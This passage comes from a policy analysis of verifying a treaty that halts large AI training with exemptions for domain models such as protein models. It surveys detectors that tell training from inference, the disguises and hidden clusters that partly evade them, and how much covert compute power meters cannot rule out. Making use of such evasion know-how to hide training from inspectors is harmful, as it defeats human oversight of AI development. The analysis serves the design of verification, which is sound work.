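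Epoch AI had found 201 confirmed and 126 possible models by mid-2025. If the share of domain models remained at 10%, roughly 20 to 33 of these would be domain models. Scher and colleagues estimated that there were 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP at about the same time, which would imply 5 to 10 domain models.

| Threshold | All models, mid-2025 | Domain models, if 10% of the total | Biological models named here |
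|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 201 to 327 | 20 to 33 | ESM3, Evo 2, xTrimoPGLM-100B |
| 10^24 FLOP | 50 to 100 | 5 to 10 | ESM3, Evo 2 |

These figures could overstate or understate the loss to science. The non-language totals include many models that generate pictures or play games, but they leave out some protein models that Epoch AI counts as language models. Non-language models may also make up a smaller share at higher thresholds. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026) sorts newer Epoch AI data by domain, but it counts a model once for every domain it serves, so adding up the categories would overstate the total.

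The forbidden models are a tiny fraction of the work in the field. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, nearly all of them released since September 2024. It has compute figures for only a small subset, which range from 10^17 to about 10^24 FLOP. Most of the 1,196 have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Epoch AI also concludes that a shortage of good data holds biologists back more than a shortage of compute does, which is the best argument that a ban at 10^24 FLOP would do little harm to science.

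Some models are more valuable than others, though, which a simple count doesn't reflect. About one in five of the models in the database is an adaptation of an earlier one, and 58 of them build on the ESM-2 family of protein models. A compute limit that prevented ESM-2 would have affected all 58. ESM-2 was well below 10^24 FLOP, so the MIRI draft would have permitted it, but the next widely used base model might exceed that limit. Few universities would be directly affected. Only 2 of the 81 large models in Epoch AI's April 2024 count came from academia alone, and Epoch AI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs in the high millions of dollars, well above MIRI's estimate of one million.

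The problem would grow over time, though perhaps more slowly than the earlier trend suggested. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI finds that compute for the leading protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, rather than eight- to tenfold. For specialised models such as AlphaFold, the rate is about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would have a successor trained with 10^24 in about three years. But the plausible range for specialised models is 1.1-fold to 7.4-fold a year, so that tenfold increase could take anywhere from 14 months to 24 years.

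Meanwhile, officials would be lowering the limit to keep up with better algorithms. If they cut it to about 10^23 after two years, as a threefold annual gain in efficiency would require, the ban would cover the 20 to 33 domain models in the table's first row, plus any that developers had built since.

### A trial classification

Ten models chosen because they are interesting can't show how often the tests disagree in general. Independent teams could find out by applying draft rules to the models in a public registry. Epoch AI's *Large-scale AI models* describes one with more than 3,600 entries, which list each model's compute, parameters and data where known.

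The teams would need a measure of agreement that allows for luck. Cohen's kappa, which psychologists often use for this, is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judgements agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the table of ten models, the compute ban and the data rule agree on six. Each permits five models and forbids five, so chance alone would produce agreement on half. Kappa is then (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2, which is poor. A random sample would probably give a higher value, because it would contain fewer hard cases.

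A trial could use perhaps 200 models, oversampling the difficult groups: those within a factor of ten of a threshold, those with mixed data and those built on a language model. American, Chinese and neutral teams would each independently classify all 200 under every rule. If two teams agreed on 90% of the sample, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

Agreement between teams would show only that a rule is clear. To find out whether it is right, a separate group would have to test the models for general abilities and for skill at AI research, both before and after a little retraining. The organisers should also include some disguised models, such as a language model labelled and documented as a chemistry tool.

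Missing information would limit the exercise. Epoch AI's compute figures are accurate only to within a factor of 3 for its most confident entries, and 10 or 30 for the rest, so a model listed at 5 × 10^23 FLOP might have taken 1.5 × 10^24. In its biology database, outsiders could check the data rule only for the 46% or so of models that share their training data, and could test only the 23% that release their weights. Some developers might open their records to the teams in confidence, which would also show how much of the disagreement comes from secrecy rather than from the rules.

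If the teams agreed once they had full records, negotiators could keep the rule and require better documentation. If the teams still disagreed about provers, video models and robots built on language models, negotiators would have to specify in an annex how the treaty treats each of these types.

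## Whether inspectors can tell domain training from general training

Even a clear rule for classifying models would be of little use if each side had to trust the other's account of what it was training. American and Chinese inspectors would have to check training runs in data centres that the other side built and operates. The table lists the tasks this involves, roughly from easiest to hardest.

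| Task | Tests that need it | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding large clusters | All four | Good for large sites that nobody is hiding |
| Telling training from inference | All four, if people may keep running existing models | Accurate on single chips and small groups; only simulated for whole data centres |
| Estimating a run's compute | Compute, and any cap on an exempt run | Weak from power use alone; better if inspectors can re-run declared work |
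| Confirming which data a run used | Data | Tested on models with up to 2 billion parameters |
| Confirming what a model is for | Purpose | No direct method |

A capability test also requires proof that the tested checkpoint came from the run in question. The digital fingerprints that help confirm data can provide this proof too.

Exemptions give inspectors one advantage, because officials can turn down an applicant that won't keep the records inspectors need. A company with a secret cluster will never apply, so this advantage doesn't extend to it.

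### Finding the clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three problems: stopping misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They consider the first two manageable, partly because authorities could, as a last resort, cut the power to a monitored facility or halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips.

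Hidden chips are harder to deal with. Epoch AI has located the facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It has also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. In one trial, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. If an owner conceals a site, even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might go undetected.

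A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's strict threshold in about a month. This is a serious problem for any halt, whether or not it exempts domain work, because the owner of a secret cluster can ignore a simple compute ban as easily as a data rule.

### Telling training from inference

The MIRI draft would let people keep running existing models, so Scher and colleagues would have monitors first check whether chips are training or doing inference. Only training updates the parameters, and the chip's power use briefly drops during an update because it moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic.

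In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for this pattern with a probe clamped around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

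They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested detection software on each disguise after training it on the other three. The software caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% after the researchers added a rule aimed at the parameter update. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

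Inspectors could get similar information more easily from the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, such as temperature and power, sampled once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, the software identified training with 98.2% accuracy and did not slow the chips down. On the disguised work that was hardest to identify, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The method also needs hardware that stops the owner from falsifying the readings.

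The software wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training runs as training. At that rate, checking 10,000 inference jobs once would produce about 306 false alarms, so inspectors would need a second method to rule them out.

A single meter for a whole building would be less intrusive than a probe on every chip. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The strongest of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the software still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small experiments, that disguise raised the compute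 needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. However, all the power data was simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm.

These detectors would help inspectors monitor chips that are supposed to be doing only inference. They would be much less useful at the protein company, where they would continually flag the exempt run as training. None of the three experiments tested whether power use could separate domain training from general training. Rahman and Tajdari's recordings, for example, included training for image classifiers as well as language models, but their software put both in one category.

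### Checking chips against a declaration

Another approach is to check whether a chip is doing the work its owner declared. Inspectors first watch the declared work and record the chip's power use. They use some of the recordings to train software to recognize normal patterns, and others to set an alarm level. Afterwards, they monitor the chip and investigate any pattern that doesn't fit.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether software could detect undeclared training from the supply current of one H200 GPU running a small language model of 168 million parameters. The declared work was inference and idling. Although the software had seen no examples of training, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden among the declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

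That false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks, because the chip was idle for most of the time. The detector raised no alarms during the only 0.475 hours of declared inference, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6.3 an hour. The disguises also did not adapt to the detector, whereas a determined government's would.

The method depends on good reference recordings, because faulty ones may cause the monitor to miss training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with training they arrange themselves.

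In principle, inspectors could record a declared protein run and watch for departures from it. This might reveal a switch to a model of a different size or design, but it would probably be much worse at revealing a change of data, because a transformer performs the same sequence of operations whether its tokens represent amino acids or word fragments. The numbers being processed do slightly affect how much energy an operation uses, but Kimpson did not test whether that difference is large enough to detect. A departure would show only that the work was undeclared, so inspectors would still have to find out what it was.

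### Estimating how much compute a run used

Inspectors can always calculate an upper limit on a run's compute from the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the run. The drug company's 1,000 H100s could perform 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in 146 days. The company declares 5 × 10^24 FLOP because it expects 40% utilisation. Inspectors then have to check that the company didn't use the spare capacity for something else.

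Power use gives only a rough answer, since the energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the chip's settings and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. The energy budget allows at most

hidden operations = (*u* × *N* + *v*) / *e*,

where *N* is the number of declared operations, *u* is the uncertainty in the energy each one uses, *v* is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything else, and *e* is the least energy that a hidden operation could take. The machine's spare capacity sets a second limit, and the smaller of the two applies.

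The paper uses measurements from NVIDIA A100 chips and gives the result as a fraction of the machine's maximum speed in its declared number format. The table applies the paper's fractions to the drug company's cluster, assuming H100s behave similarly.

| What inspectors know | Fraction they can't rule out | Hidden compute on the drug company's cluster (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power use only, worst case | 1.16 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
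| Power use only, lowest amount a tested schedule could hide | 0.41 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Power use under the tightest restrictions, including re-running declared work | 0.059 | 7.4 × 10^23 |

The first fraction can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format, so inspectors with only a power meter could miss a second run as large as the declared one. Under the tightest restrictions, the hidden amount falls below MIRI's strict threshold but is still about seven times what its draft allows for post-training an existing model. A power meter is useful alongside other checks, but inspectors can't use it to enforce a precise cap.

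Network limits may be easier to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests restricting the connections between groups of chips, so that no group can contribute to a large run elsewhere. It rates this as one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon, because the technology already exists. Such a limit would stop the protein company's exempt cluster from joining a general run in another building, but it would not show what the company trained on the cluster.

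### Confirming which data went in

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and list 15 ways to monitor known chips. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors, but only four include cryptographic proof of training and three include re-running declared work. These last two methods matter most for a data exemption because they can connect a finished model to particular data.

Re-running works as follows:

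1. Before training, the developer gives inspectors a plan and a cryptographic fingerprint of the data. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files. Changing even one letter in them produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly construct other files that give the same one.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, fingerprints each one and records which data the model processed between them.
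3. Inspectors choose some of these segments at random, after the developer has committed to the records.
4. For each segment, they load the first checkpoint, train it on the recorded data and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
5. They also examine the data itself, to decide whether the treaty permits it.

Inspectors can't repeat the whole run and expect the same model. *SciCheck* (2026), which proposes a similar system for scientific claims, explains that two runs from different random starting points produce different but equally valid parameters. Rerunning a short segment from a known checkpoint should give almost the same result each time. Small differences remain because, as *Hawkeye* (2026) notes, the same calculation can give different numbers on different hardware, or on the same hardware with a different schedule. Inspectors therefore have to allow some tolerance or control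 the hardware closely.

The chance of catching a false record depends on how many segments they check. If a share *f* of the segments is false and inspectors re-run *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

Suppose the treaty caps general training at 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the drug company's run. Inspectors would have to re-run about 1,500 segments to have a 95% chance of detecting that much undeclared text. If the run had 10,000 segments, this would take 15% of its compute, or 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. With 100,000 shorter segments, it would take 1.5%.

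But shorter segments require more storage. A full checkpoint of a model with 100 billion parameters might occupy 1.2 terabytes, so 100,000 of them would fill 120,000 terabytes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a compromise in which the developer saves fewer checkpoints and the verifier uses more computation to recreate the missing ones.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that avoids most of this storage by checking the run as it happens. The system fingerprints the data and parameters at every update and replays a random 1% of the updates. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it almost always detected added, removed or substituted data when the amount was large enough to poison a model. It outperformed a 2023 method by Dami Choi and colleagues, which checks the model for statistical traces of the declared data and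 often misses extra data.

Random replay works particularly well on long runs. If 2,000 of a run's million updates used undeclared text, the chance that a 1% sample would miss them all is 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion.

In its reference test, the system added up to 19% to the training time and 11% to memory use. At the same overhead, the drug company's run would take 174 days instead of 146, but its model is 50 times larger than any that Liu and Sharma tested. They designed the system for scientists who want to prove their results. Its fast version relies on a protected program that runs on the developer's own machine, and they assume the developer can't tamper with it. That assumption is reasonable for most researchers but risky for a government, so inspectors might prefer to replay the updates on their own chips.

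A fingerprint shows that data hasn't changed, but it doesn't show what the data contains. Software could check the contents by scanning all 8.3 trillion tokens in the drug company's data for anything that isn't a molecule or a protein, and inspectors could read a random sample. If general text made up 1% of the data, a sample of 10,000 passages would include about 100 passages of it. Checking protein data should therefore be fairly easy if the company gives inspectors access, although they would still need provenance records to spot synthetic sequences.

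### Proving something about data without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system that applies these proofs to training. The developer commits to the data and the model, then proves that training on that data produced that model. Auditors can later request calculations on the hidden data. Under a halt, auditors of a protein model might ask what percentage of its training tokens were not amino acids.

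*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) discusses a related method, distributional attestation, which certifies statistical properties of a dataset without revealing individual examples. Inspectors could in theory use either method to enforce a limit on general data while keeping a drug company's molecules secret.

The obstacle is that current proof systems still require a lot of computation and are difficult to use for routine training of large models, according to *OVIG* (2026). Liu and Sharma cite one that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving one update to the drug company's model could take nearly three hours, and proving 100,000 updates could take more than 30 years. Better methods and more machines would shorten this, but negotiators shouldn't write a treaty that depends on these systems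 yet.

Confidential computing is a faster alternative. A protected part of the chip runs the program and signs a statement about it that outsiders can check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that customers could use this to prove particular facts about their work to a regulator without revealing code or data. The regulator has to trust the chip, though, and China might doubt a statement signed by American-designed hardware.

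### Confirming what a model is for

Inspectors can't measure purpose, so a licence granted for a particular purpose would have to rely on conditions they can observe, such as where the weights are and who has access to them. Those conditions are harder to observe once training ends. *The Closing Window* points out that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and says that a state probably couldn't prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

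Such conditions could work for a model that stays in one building. If the hospitals wanted to run their diagnostic model at 50 sites, the inspectors would have to monitor all 50.

### Patient records, military data and trade secrets

The hospitals could hardly give foreign officials a copy of their patients' records. They might let inspectors read a sample, with names removed, in a secure room. *ZKPROV* (2025) proposes another option, a way to prove that a model was trained on an authenticated dataset without revealing the contents. A national health authority could authenticate the records, but the other government would then have to trust that authority.

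Even perfect verification wouldn't settle the hospitals' case, because it would only confirm that they trained on patients' records, which everyone already knew. The protein company is in a better position because inspectors can verify the fact that justifies its exemption.

Physical probes could expose trade secrets even if inspectors never open a file. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of models, and have reconstructed users' text from traces of a model's internal activity. A probe that detects forbidden training might therefore also help a rival copy permitted work. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring probes to sample at a lower rate, which should reveal fewer details. Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector worked almost as well when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256.

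An article in War on the Rocks calls the underlying requirement "filterability". Inspectors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected and kept. The article warns that nobody knows whether AI monitoring can meet this requirement against a hostile state. Even harmless-looking records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and future AI might extract more from stored data than anyone can today.

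Warhead inspectors face a similar problem. They can compare a warhead's radiation with that of a known example, called a template, using a computer that reports only whether the two match. Kimpson likens his reference recordings to these templates and notes that the hard part is showing that the template is genuine.

Military data centres are probably the hardest case. *The Closing Window* says governments may refuse to let anyone track the chips inside them. War on the Rocks says inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and which facilities support its security agencies. A treaty could avoid part of this problem by allowing exempt runs only in civilian facilities. The armed forces would then have to train large domain models at sites that rivals could inspect. This rule wouldn't help inspectors find secret training at military sites, but nobody could defend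 such training as exempt.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. According to War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three visits a year and the Americans were asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

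Neither number came from a scientific calculation. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but seven visits would still leave some doubt. Scientists could estimate the remaining doubt, but governments had to decide how much doubt they could accept and how much spying they would risk to reduce it.

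Negotiators of an AI halt would face the same decision when they set alarm levels, tolerances and the number of segments to re-run. If 10,000 chips each produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, as Kimpson's did, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. No government would allow a visit for each one. Inspectors could combine readings and respond only to repeated alarms, but they might then miss some real violations. A government that feared superintelligence more than espionage would accept more visits than one with the opposite priorities.

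In 1963, the two sides continued to allow the tests they couldn't verify. A halt could do the opposite and exempt only training that inspectors can verify. The protein company could probably qualify by opening its data and letting inspectors re-run parts of its training, but the hospitals probably couldn't qualify even if they were honest.
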